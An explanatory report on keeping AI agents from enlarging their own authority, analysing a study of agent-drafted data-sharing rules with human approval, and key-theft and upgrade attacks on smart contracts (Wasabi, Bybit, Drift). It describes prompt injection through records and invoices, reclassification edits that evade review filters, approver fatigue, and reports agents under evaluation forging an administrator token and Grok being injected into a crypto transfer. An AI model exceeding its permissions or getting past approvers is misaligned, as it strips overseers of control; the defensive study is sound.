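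The study's example is international trade, in which exporters, carriers and customs portals exchange documents such as certificates of origin and packing lists. Each exporter runs a program called a connector, which checks each customer's request for data against the agreement with that customer and refuses requests the agreement doesn't allow.

Thousands of small exporters keep their records in different formats, so somebody has to match each exporter's columns to a shared vocabulary and write rules for sharing the data. An agent can draft both, but it must first read the column names and some of the data. A customer who can get text into those records could plant an instruction for the drafting agent, whose rules would then apply to the customer's own agents.

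Lee and Lee propose that an agent may draft the rules and be subject to them, but may never make them binding. They call whoever makes a rule binding its author, even if someone else wrote the words. In their design, the agent submits a draft, a person approves it, and a separate service publishes it.

### Why the agent cannot enlarge its own rights

The published rules and the definitions they use form the commitment store. Lee and Lee make four assumptions about it:

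1. The agent has no action that publishes anything.
2. The publishing service accepts a draft only with an approval record from a separate approval service.
3. No sequence of agent actions, however long, produces an approval record.
4. When a customer's agent negotiates an agreement, the terms come from the exporter's store and not from the agent's request.

None of the agent's actions publishes a rule or produces the record that the publishing service requires, so the store stays the same however many actions the agent takes. The agent can still negotiate new agreements, but they give it only rights that the store already offered, so the agent cannot enlarge its rights by itself.

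The assumption about negotiation needs checking, because the customer's agent controls one side of the talks. Lee and Lee ran twelve negotiations on existing connector software. Whenever the customer's side asked for wider terms, the exporter's side sent back the stored ones. However, after the exporter had widened its terms, a customer who quoted the old offer received the wider terms. The customer therefore gets the terms that the exporter has stored at that moment, even if the offer it saw was different.

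Nobody has tested whether an agent could forge an approval record, but the risk is real. Lee and Lee describe an incident from July 2026 in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI exploited a flaw in a package server to make a forged administrator token valid. If an agent could do the same to the approval service, the argument would fail.

The result answers an old question about access control. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman described a computer system as a table of each user's rights to each file, and a set of commands that change the table. They asked whether a given user can ever acquire a given right, which they called the safety question. One command can make another possible and the table can grow without limit, so nobody can check every state. They proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for all such systems.

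The question is easier to answer for restricted systems. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) mentions one, studied by Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed to answer it grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Lee and Lee go further and remove the agent's ability to change the table at all, so the answer is immediately "no", a result they call shallow by design.

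### How a draft can mislead the approver

The result covers only what the agent can do without a person's help. The agent still writes the text that the approver reads. If the approver accepts a harmful draft, the store changes even though all four assumptions hold. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the approver as the deputy. Lee and Lee assume that approvers are honest but have limited attention.

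To find out how much a single edit could change, the researchers made 90 separate edits to one agreement about certificates of origin. Most loosened the rules, for example by adding a permission, narrowing a prohibition or deleting a duty. The researchers preregistered the test, fixing its method before generating the edits.

For each edit, they compared the software's decisions before and after on 344,512 possible requests, covering every combination of seven parties, eight purposes, and 6,152 choices of action and data fields. Of the 90 edits, 75 had an effect. Of those, 62 changed which requests the rules allowed and 19 weakened a duty, including six that did both. The other 15 changed nothing, often because another condition was already stricter.

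The design includes a filter that compares each draft with the current rules and flags drafts that relax them. Two approvers must review each flagged draft, while the rest go through ordinary human review. Lee and Lee tested two readings of the filter's conditions. Under the broad reading, the filter flags any relaxation, while under the narrow one it flags, for example, a draft that deletes a prohibition but not one that only weakens it.

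| What the filter examines | Reading | Missed, of 75 edits with an effect | Flagged, of 15 edits without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | narrow | 39 | 2 |
| Rules only | broad | 6 | 15 |
| Rules and data classifications | narrow | 33 | 2 |
| Rules and data classifications | broad | 0 | 15 |

Of the 33 edits that the narrow reading missed even with classifications included, 18 narrowed a prohibition and ten disabled or narrowed a duty. Another four gave rights to a new organisation, which the filter missed because it checked for new agents. The last let an agent pass a wider range of data to a helper agent. An attacker who knows the filter checks for deletions can leave a prohibition in place and add an exception to it.

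### Changing a rule without touching its text

The six edits that only the classification check caught did not change the rules. In the test agreement, each field of a certificate belongs to one of three classes: public facts such as the country of origin, commercial quantities such as the declared value, and identities such as the consignee, who receives the goods. The customer's agent may read the first two classes, and the software must remove identities before the agent sees the document.

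Suppose a draft moves the consignee from "identities" to "public facts". The agent can now read the consignee's name. The rule to remove identities is still there, and the software still removes the exporter's and the producer's names, so nothing appears broken. To an approver, the edit looks like a corrected label. In the test, moving one identity field to the public class allowed 80 requests that the rules had denied.

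Other stored limits have the same weakness. If a company allows its purchasing agent to spend no more than 100 dollars per order with new suppliers, anyone who can mark a supplier as "established" can lift the limit for that supplier. A rule's amendment channel therefore includes changes to any definition the rule relies on. Older security models addressed this problem. Fei and colleagues mention the tranquility principle from the 1970s, which keeps the labels of active objects fixed during normal operation.

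Lee and Lee would keep all classifications in a central registry. Two approvers would receive every change to a classification, even one that seems to tighten the rules. The registry would also list the agreements that use each field, so that someone can review those agreements again.

Classification can go wrong even without an attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as spending and deleting. When a simulated user banned a category, the software failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged in it because the model had misclassified them.

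Even a correct class covers only the fields it lists. When Lee and Lee just told the model to protect identities, the protected values entered its context in all 105 test cases. When software removed the fields first, no protected values entered it. But in seven harder cases, such as a name inside a free-text remark, the software let the protected value through every time.

### Four safeguards and the people they need

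Lee and Lee propose four ways to make a misleading draft harder to get approved, though they don't expect to stop every one. One is the filter that flags relaxations, and another is to show approvers only what would change. When an exporter joins, there is nothing to compare the draft with, so two approvers review all of it and a person confirms the class of every field.

They would also limit how many flagged drafts each approver may decide in a given period. The rest would wait, and the system would publish the length of the queue. Since an attacker could then block the queue with harmless drafts, each company would have a quota. In a simulation with one company flooding the system, approvers handled 7,116 drafts from other companies with quotas, compared with 3,340 without them.

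Finally, each approval would apply only to the exact text the person reviewed. The approval record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the draft's text that changes if the text does. The record can be used only once and soon expires. These checks don't help if the approver's screen shows different text from what the software reads, which an attacker can sometimes arrange with hidden characters.

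All this takes staff. Let *N* companies each submit *λ* drafts per period. A share *π* are first publications, and the filter flags a share *e* of the rest. A pool of *K* approvers who can each review *C* drafts keeps up as long as

*Nλ*[*π* + (1 − *π*)*e*] ≤ *KC*.

For example, 1,000 companies that each submit a draft every five periods produce 200 drafts per period. If 5% are first publications and the filter flags 71% of the others, about 145 drafts need close review. At 20 reviews per approver, that takes eight approvers. Lee and Lee estimate one approver for every 20 to 138 companies across the situations they modelled. Their formula seems to count each flagged draft once, although two people have to review it, so the number of approvers needed could be twice as high.

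The 71% comes from an earlier set of 380 drafts, about three quarters of which were attacks. If nine drafts in ten were harmless and a tenth of those changed a classification, the filter would flag an estimated 17% of drafts. Both figures use the narrow reading of the filter. The broad reading would flag more drafts, but nobody has measured how many more.

Each company could instead review its own drafts and send only those that change a shared definition to a central pool of approvers. At 0.6 drafts per company per period, a pool of three could handle 5,000 companies if at most 2% of drafts change a shared definition. If 34% do, as in the earlier set, it could handle only 292. The real share is unknown.

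### What Lee and Lee have yet to build and measure

The central registry does not exist yet, so the test simulated it. The filter's success with all six reclassifications therefore follows from how Lee and Lee defined the filter and is weak evidence of how a working system would perform. Existing connector software rejected the detailed rules in the test, so Lee and Lee evaluated the edits with their own program. They have also designed limits on what an agent may delegate to helper agents but haven't tested them.

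They chose the edits to cover different kinds of change, so 75 out of 90 is not an estimate of how often an agent's drafts would be harmful. They also tried one edit at a time. An attacker might spread a change over several drafts that each look harmless, or combine permitted actions to reach a forbidden result. The design has no defence against such combinations.

The proof also covers only gaining rights, not losing them. In another test, Lee and Lee revoked an agreement and kept sending requests. The connector software records revocations in a separate register. A program that checked the agreement but not the register approved all 439 requests in the 30 seconds after the revocation, while a program that checked both refused within 34 milliseconds.

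Most importantly, the study did not measure how often approvers reject a harmful draft after the filter flags it. Reviewers must agree to take part in such a test. In the best-known earlier attempt, researchers sent faulty code to software maintainers without their consent and later withdrew the paper.

### How much an approver helps

The missing figure determines how much protection the approver adds. In the fraudulent supplier example, each doctored invoice has a probability *p* = 0.001 of making the purchasing agent cancel its spending limit. If the agent can cancel the limit by itself, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 63%.

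Now suppose the agent can only draft the cancellation, and the finance manager wrongly consents with probability *q* = 0.01. Each try succeeds with probability *pq* = 0.00001, so the probability that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − (1 − *pq*)^1000 ≈ 1%.

The supplier would need about 69,000 invoices for an even chance, up from 693. On average, only one invoice in a thousand reaches the manager.

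An error rate of 1% may be optimistic. In a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and answered its permission requests. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the automated check.

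Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the bad actions. Those who also saw the exact action, the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those whose display stated the action's consequence approved 24.2%. The table applies these error rates to the supplier's invoices.

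| Approver | Wrongly consents | Supplier succeeds within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Careful manager (assumed) | 1% | 1% |
| Automated check in Claude Code | 11% | 10% |
| Volunteers who saw the consequence | 24% | 21% |
| Volunteers who saw a full log | 32.5% | 28% |
| Volunteers who saw a short description | 55% | 42% |
| Paid testers of Claude Code | 86% | 58% |
| No approver | – | 63% |

Neither study involved changes to rules, which people may read more carefully than commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. A finance manager who sees one request a month to cancel a spending limit would probably review it better than a tester answering dozens of prompts.

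### When the two barriers fail together

Multiplying *p* by *q* assumes that the manager is equally likely to miss any bad draft. An attacker will look for the drafts that the manager tends to miss. Suppose the manager rejects 99 of 100 kinds of bad draft but always accepts the other kind, such as a request to mark a supplier as established. The manager's average error rate is still 1%, but an attacker who uses only that kind of draft again has a 63% chance of success.

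A second approver helps less if both make the same mistakes. If two managers each err 1% of the time and the correlation between their errors is *φ*, both consent to a bad draft with probability

*q*² + *φq*(1 − *q*).

If the two managers' errors are independent, this is 0.01%. If their errors are correlated with *φ* = 0.39, it is about 0.4%, so adding the second manager reduces the chance of success by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

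*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation by having nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The correlation could be different for rule changes, but a company that uses several models as approvers shouldn't count them as separate safeguards, especially if they all read the same doctored invoice. People can make the same mistake together too, as when attackers deceived several key-holders of a blockchain contract at once.

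Approvers also become less careful. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents may have improved in that time, so some of the extra trust may have been justified.

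Reducing the number of requests may not fix this. Yan compared people who were asked to approve every action of a simulated assistant with people who first set rules for when it should ask. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. But people with rules approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the assistant's task, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because people with rules saw only the requests they had chosen to see.

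Rare problems are also harder to spot. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. If reviewing drafts works similarly, making the agent harder to fool also makes its approver less reliable. If *p* fell tenfold and *q* rose as much as the miss rate did in that experiment, the attacker's chance per try would fall by a factor of only 2.3.

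*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together did not stop them from missing rare targets. Of seven measures that researchers tried, only short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped, and these also caused more false alarms. A company could imitate these periods by occasionally sending its approvers batches of drafts with known faults.

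The explanation attached to a draft can mislead the approver too. If the agent writes the explanation, the invoice that led it to draft a cancellation can also supply a convincing reason to cancel. Agents' accounts leave out a lot even when nobody is attacking. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and they were no more complete when a person later had to correct the work.

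A better display of the agent's steps may make people feel safer without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a new design helped twelve people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

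Hossain and colleagues build their statement of consequences from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than from the agent's own account. Volunteers approved fewer bad actions with this statement than with a log of the same facts, though the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, each group approved 7 of 30 bad actions.

For a change to rules, software could produce such a statement by running the same set of requests under the old and new versions, as Lee and Lee did in their test. The approver would then read that the customer's agent could see the consignee's name, rather than that a field had moved from one class to another. The comparison would have to include the definitions as well as the rules, since reclassifying a field doesn't change the text of the rules.

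## One key that can replace a contract's code: the Wasabi theft

A company that keeps its agent's commitments in its own database can always rewrite them, however many approvers it appoints. A smart contract seems to offer a stronger guarantee. It is a program that can hold money and pay it out according to its code, and it is stored on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain together.

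### A promise at a fixed address

On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such programs, developers cannot by default change a contract's code after publishing it. Li, Yang and colleagues explain in *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) that this lets people use a contract without trusting a central authority. For example, a customer who reads the withdrawal rule on Monday knows the same rule will apply on Friday.

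The drawback is that developers can't fix mistakes or add features, so since 2016 many have built upgradeable contracts, whose code they can replace while the address and assets stay the same. In the usual design, a proxy contract at a fixed address holds the money, the customers' balances and the address of a second contract, which contains the rules. When a customer sends a request, the proxy runs the second contract's code as if it were its own, so that code can change the balances and pay out the money. To upgrade, the developers publish a contract with the new rules and store its address in the proxy.

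Suppose Alice keeps 10 coins in a savings contract that holds 1,000 in total, and the administrator switches it to new code:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Address that Alice uses | A | A |
| Stored address of the code | B | C |
| Alice's recorded balance | 10 | 10 |
| Withdrawal rule | pay customers up to their balance | pay only the administrator |
| Alice asks for 10 | she gets 10 | she gets nothing |
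| The administrator, who has no balance, asks for 1,000 | refused | gets 1,000 |

The blockchain runs both versions exactly as written. What the contract promises Alice depends on the stored address of the code, and therefore on whoever can change that address. In one common variant, the upgrade code is part of the replaceable rules, so an upgrade can also change who may make the next one.

The blockchain is public, so Alice could watch for such changes, but she might not notice them. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) found 83,085 contracts on two blockchains whose code had changed in this way. The websites most people use to inspect those blockchains failed to recognise 77% of these contracts as upgraded.

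*Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) estimates that about 3% of more than 44 million contracts are upgradeable. Some of them hold a lot of money. An admin key is a secret cryptographic key that authorises privileged changes to a contract. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that contracts exposed through such keys hold about 2.5 million ether (Ethereum's currency) and 200 billion dollars in other digital assets.

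### What happened at Wasabi

Wasabi Protocol ran a platform for trading with borrowed money, and its contracts held customers' deposits on several blockchains. One private key controlled the single account that had full authority over those contracts. Whoever held the key could move deposits, replace the contracts' code and give other accounts the same powers. No change needed a second signature. According to Halborn, a security firm, the software could have delayed changes, but Wasabi had set the delay to zero.

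In April 2026 an attacker stole the key. ChainCatcher's *Wasabi Protocol updates on the progress of security incident handling* (2026) reports the company's explanation. A public server used for analysis exposed a copy of its memory without proper password protection. The copy contained login details for another server, which the attacker used to reach the key.

Hypernative's *When the Deployer Key Is the Only Admin* (2026) reconstructs the theft from blockchain records. At 07:48 UTC, Wasabi's administrator account granted full authority to an address that the attacker had chosen. The first money left at 07:49. The attacker used two methods:

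1. An existing function let an administrator send a vault's deposits to an outside investment "strategy". It accepted any address as the destination, so the attacker supplied one of their own. Eight Ethereum vaults lost about 2 million dollars in a single transaction, and vaults on another blockchain, Base, lost about 2.5 million.
2. The attacker replaced the code of several trading pools with a version that sent their balances to the attacker.

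Halborn attributes the theft to the replaced code alone, but if Hypernative's early figures are right, most of the money left through the first method, which needed no new code. Making the code permanent would then have saved only a small part of the money, because the original code already let an administrator send deposits anywhere. For a customer checking whether a contract's promise can be broken, the powers in the current code matter as much as the power to replace it.

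Early reports put the loss at about 5 million dollars. Wasabi later counted 4.8 million in customers' money and 0.9 million of its own. MPost's *Wasabi Protocol Exploit Drains Over $5M Across Multiple Chains* reports that the security firm Blockaid warned that customers' tokens might still show their old value although the money behind them was gone, much like Alice's balance of 10.

The contracts' access checks worked throughout, and Hypernative found no bug in the code. The key let its holder propose, approve and apply any change, and the blockchain recorded each one accurately. Wasabi's customers had about a minute between the grant appearing in that public record and the first loss. Hypernative, which sells monitoring, reports that its system flagged one of the attacker's contracts at 07:46, but Wasabi was not one of its customers. Hypernative also reports that the attacker deployed that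 contract after the grant at 07:48, so it is unclear how much warning there was.

The attacker could still do more damage after the theft. When Hypernative published its analysis on 1 May, the stolen key and the attacker's contracts still had administrator rights, and the altered pools still ran the attacker's code.

An incident at StakeDAO, another crypto finance project, followed in May 2026. One key was enough to redirect a configuration entry, and the damage came within seconds. Such an entry tells software where to look up its rules, so changing it can leave the original rules intact but unused.

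Attacks this fast seem to be common. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) covers 72 attacks on bridges, which are services that move tokens between blockchains. In four of the seven cases where the timing could be established, the money left within an hour of a privileged change, such as the appointment of a new owner.

### How common key theft is

Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that compromised keys accounted for 43.8% of the funds stolen in crypto hacks in 2024. Newer figures vary widely. Beyer's *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) classified 218 incidents over more than four years. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and a Blockaid report, described in The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026), cover the first half of 2026.

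| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, cited by Trail of Bits | 2024 | compromised private keys | 43.8% |
| Beyer | January 2022 to March 2026 | compromised private keys | 24.4% |
| CertiK | January to June 2026 | compromised wallets | 34% |
| Blockaid, reported by The Defiant | January to June 2026 | keys, signing systems and privileged access | 74% |
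| Ahmadvand and colleagues | June 2021 to July 2026, bridges only | compromised admin keys | 5% |

Much of the variation comes from definitions. Beyer classifies the largest theft in the period, $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit, as phishing. Counting it as key compromise would raise Beyer's figure from 24% to 43%. CertiK attributes its total mainly to two thefts, but together they exceed that total, so at least one must belong partly or wholly in another category.

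Most of these figures also include thefts from ordinary wallets, where a thief with the key simply spends the money. Fewer thefts work by changing a contract's rules. Wang and colleagues found 14 incidents in which someone used an upgrade to insert malicious code, with losses of $115 million. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) describes an earlier case in which an attacker stole PAID Network's admin key and changed the contract's code to create and destroy tokens at will.

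Many more contracts have this weakness than have suffered an attack. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scanned 244,424 contracts for single points of failure, such as an upgrade that one key can authorise or a management change that takes effect without delay, and found at least one in about a third of them.

An ordinary security audit may not show a customer how well the owners protect their keys. Beyer points out that auditors review a contract's source code, not how its owners store their keys, and that nearly half of the 218 incidents involved projects with at least one public audit. *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (2023) concludes that customers have to trust both the people with special powers and how they handle their keys.

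But customers can often see how many keys a change requires. Ahmadvand and colleagues examined 29 attacks that exploited a bridge's setup rather than a bug, and in 21 of them the weakness was visible on the blockchain beforehand. In Li's model of hidden commitment power, borrowers suffer because investors can't tell strong commitments from weak ones. With these bridges, the information was often public, and people deposited their money anyway. They may not have looked, or may have thought the returns justified the risk.

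### Four levels of protection

Trail of Bits, a security firm that advises on contract design, ranks contracts by how well they can withstand the loss of a key:

| Level | Who can change the contract | What an attacker needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one account | one key | one theft gives complete control |
| 2 | several key-holders together | enough keys, or enough deceived key-holders | the group still controls everything, and changes take effect at once |
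| 3 | separate groups with different powers, and delays on risky changes | enough signatures, and nobody who cancels the change in time | more parts to set up wrongly, and someone must keep watch |
| 4 | nobody, apart from very limited powers | a flaw in the design or code | nobody can step in during an emergency |

Wasabi was at level 1. A purchasing agent that can cancel its own spending limit is also at level 1, and its login serves as the key.

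At level 3, upgrades need many signatures and a long delay, but a few signers can pause the contract immediately in an emergency. This is the same asymmetry as in the designs that allow an agent's permissions to be tightened freely but require approval to loosen them. Level 4 isn't practical for every service. Trail of Bits gives the example of an exchange that stores customers' money, where somebody must have the authority to pay it out.

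The ranking is advice based on experience, and Trail of Bits doesn't measure how much each level reduces losses. Ahmadvand and colleagues tested a similar but more detailed scale by replaying past bridge attacks in a model. In all 48 comparisons where the level of protection affected the loss, the higher level had the smaller loss. They chose the attacks and built the model, so the result is stronger evidence for the order of the levels than for how much each one reduces losses.

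They also recommend a limit on how quickly money can leave. Suppose withdrawals share an allowance that starts at *C*₀ and refills at a rate *r*, and staff take a time Δ to notice an attack and stop all payments. If the contract holds *V*, the loss is at most

min{*V*, *C*₀ + *r*Δ}.

With an allowance of 500,000 dollars that refills at 500,000 a day, an attacker whom staff stopped after two hours could take about 542,000. Wasabi lost ten times as much. However, customers with large deposits would need several days to withdraw them. If the stolen key can raise the limit, the attacker can again take *V*, so Wasabi would have needed to prevent its administrator account from changing the limit.

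### Controlling a key and controlling a context

The fraudulent supplier who gets a purchasing agent to cancel its limit does much the same thing as the Wasabi attacker. In both cases the software enforces the current rule correctly, but the attacker gains the authority to replace it. Taking control of a key is very different from taking control of an agent's context, so the two attacks call for different defences.

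An attacker has almost no chance of guessing a properly generated key. Ethereum has about 10^77 possible private keys, so a trillion guesses would have about a 1 in 10^65 chance of finding a particular one. A model has no comparable protection against repeated attempts, and the fraudulent supplier may need only a few hundred doctored invoices to fool it.

However, attackers can sometimes guess a key. Fortune (2026) reports that a 2021 update to Coldcard, a device for storing bitcoin keys, made the device generate recovery phrases in a predictable way, so attackers could try likely phrases on their own computers until they found real wallets. Attackers can also sometimes gain control without a key. OWASP's *SC10:2026 Proxy & Upgradeability Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how attackers stole $1.55 million from Kinto Protocol by taking control of new proxies before the developers had finished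 setting them up, then using them months later. Both weaknesses came from specific mistakes that developers can avoid, whereas language models respond to text by design.

A key-holder can also keep a key offline and secret. The company can't close off a purchasing agent's context in the same way, because the agent has to read what outsiders write to do its job.

In May 2026 an attacker took tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok's X account without stealing a key. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes a statement from Bankr, the wallet's operator, that a prompt injection had led Grok to issue the transfer instruction. Estimates of the loss range from about $150,000 to $216,000. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid considers the theft the first of its kind and expects more.

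The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. Wasabi's staff could tell that the grant at 07:48 was fraudulent because they hadn't made it. When a purchasing agent cancels its limit, the log shows the right agent using its own login, perhaps with a plausible reason copied from an invoice. The finance manager has to judge whether the reason was good, which is harder than recognising a grant that no one on staff made. However, failed attempts to trick the agent are easier to detect because they leave doctored invoices in the company's inbox, where other software could find and count them, whereas an attacker can guess at keys without the owner knowing.

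After a key theft, the owner can recover by moving the authority to a new key, cancelling any powers the thief granted and restoring the code. In the purchasing agent's case, the company has to change the rules for cancelling the limit. Giving the agent a new password would not help, because the supplier never had the old one and can simply send another invoice.

In other respects, a captured context is less useful to an attacker than a stolen key, because the key works every time for every operation it authorises, while an injected instruction works only if the model follows it. If an attack needs three separate changes and the model makes each one with an independent probability of 10%, the attack succeeds once in a thousand tries. The attacker can avoid this problem by starting with a change that transfers authority, as the Wasabi attacker did by making another address an administrator.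 A supplier who gets the agent to add a new approver has to fool the model only once. An operator that lets its agent change some settings should therefore keep the power to appoint approvers or administrators out of the agent's reach.

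## Several approvers and a delay: Bybit, Drift and two token issuers

The Wasabi attacker needed one key and faced no delay. Owners who want to avoid that risk can use a multisignature, which requires a set number of key-holders to sign a change. They can also add a timelock, which enforces a delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. Two companies that required several signatures still suffered large losses, and the signatures were genuine in both cases. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required three signatures and lost about 1.5 billion dollars in February 2025. Drift, a trading platform, required two and lost about 285 million dollars in April 2026.

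### What more signatures and a delay can add

Suppose an attacker asks every key-holder to sign a harmful change, and each one wrongly agrees with probability *q*, independently of the others. If the change needs *m* signatures from *n* people, the attacker's chance of success is the sum, for *k* from *m* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. For *q* = 10%, this gives:

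| Signatures needed | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 27% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% |

A 2-of-5 council is only slightly harder to fool than one person, because the attacker can try all five members and needs only two. If *q*, the chance of fooling any one member, is above about 13%, the council is easier to fool than one person. Its main advantages are that one stolen key is not enough to approve an action and that the council can still act when three members are away. Requiring more signatures makes absences a bigger problem. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* notes that a 3-of-5 council can stall for hours or days when members are unreachable.

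A timelock gives people who did not approve a change a chance to respond. But it only helps if the pending change is visible and someone notices it, understands it, and can either cancel it or withdraw their money in time.

A delay can also help when the company itself wants to drop a customer. Requiring a second manager's signature would probably not prevent that. A supplier who learns two days ahead that the purchasing agent's promise to pay will end can hold back the shipment. The notice does little for a buyer who has already paid and can't get a refund.

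### Bybit: three signers and one altered web page

Bybit kept much of its ether in a wallet contract from a company called Safe, and its staff used Safe's website to prepare and sign transfers. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's wallets. Nobody at Bybit could make such a transfer alone, according to a *New York Times* report that the Oman Observer reprinted as *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025).

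The attackers had started with Safe, where they broke into a developer's laptop on 4 February, according to Safe's findings reported in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025) reports the forensic firm Sygnia's finding that someone altered the code of Safe's website on 19 February to tamper with Bybit's transactions, and removed the alteration two minutes after the theft.

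The website showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent different data to their signing devices. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signatures authorised a change to the stored address of the wallet's code. The wallet then ran the attackers' code, which let them take everything without collecting three signatures again. About half an hour after signing, Zhou heard from his finance chief that the ether was gone.

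The signing device was the signers' best chance to notice the problem, because it received the real data. Zhou, who signed last, admitted that he checked the website but not the details on the device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Checking the device might not have been enough, because Rivas and colleagues show that the two transactions looked much alike on such devices, partly because the wallet software could not translate the important part into plain language. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January. Misreading signature requests seems to be common. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) found misunderstanding and misplaced confidence among wallet users who read raw signature data.

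On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Sygnia later found the altered code in the browser files of all three signers, whose browsers had picked it up by loading the website as usual. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

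The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its website. This is compatible with Sygnia's findings, because the attackers altered the copy of the website that users received. Signers depend on that copy, so the statement gives them little assurance.

Estimates of Bybit's loss range from 1.4 to 1.5 billion dollars. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives the higher figure and attributes the theft to North Korea.

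### Drift: approvals collected in advance

Drift ran a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Its five-person Security Council could take emergency action without waiting for a vote of the project's wider membership. Any two of the five could authorise a change, and it took effect at once.

The order of events below combines BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), The Record's *It reads like a spy novel* (which describes Drift's own post-mortem), and an analysis by the research firm Four Pillars.

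| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | People posing as a trading firm meet Drift contributors at a conference and stay in touch for six months |
| 23 March 2026 | Blockchain records suggest that two council members have signed approvals that do not expire |
| 27 March | Drift changes the council's membership, which invalidates those approvals |
| 30 March | The attackers again have approvals from two members, now of the new council |
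| 1 April, 16:05 UTC | The attackers use the approvals to transfer control of Drift to themselves |
| The next 12 minutes or so | They make 31 withdrawals |
| About 18:10 UTC | Drift asks users to stop making deposits |

Once in control, the attackers made Drift accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, at a price they set. Drift limited how fast money could leave, but whoever controlled the platform could raise those limits, and the attackers raised them on five markets by a factor of 20 or more. According to Four Pillars, a single transaction removed these protections.

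It isn't certain how the attackers obtained the approvals. Collins (2026), in *Why the Drift Protocol Hack Changes Everything About Web3 Security*, quotes Drift as saying that they probably used "targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation". According to the post-mortem, shared code or a test app may also have infected contributors' devices. BlockSec says the attackers did not compromise the signers' keys. These accounts can all be true, since an infected computer can show its owner a misleading request without revealing the key. All the signers kept their keys on offline devices, which protected the keys but did not make clear what the signers were approving.

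Accounts also differ on what share of Drift's money the attackers took. BlockSec puts the loss at 285.3 million dollars. Blockaid describes this as more than half of the money on the platform, but it was more than 90% if Four Pillars is right that the platform held about 309 million just before the theft. In April, Drift's post-mortem linked the attack to a North Korean group that researchers call UNC4736. By June, Drift (2026) reported that the security firm Mandiant had attributed it to a different North Korean group, UNC6862.

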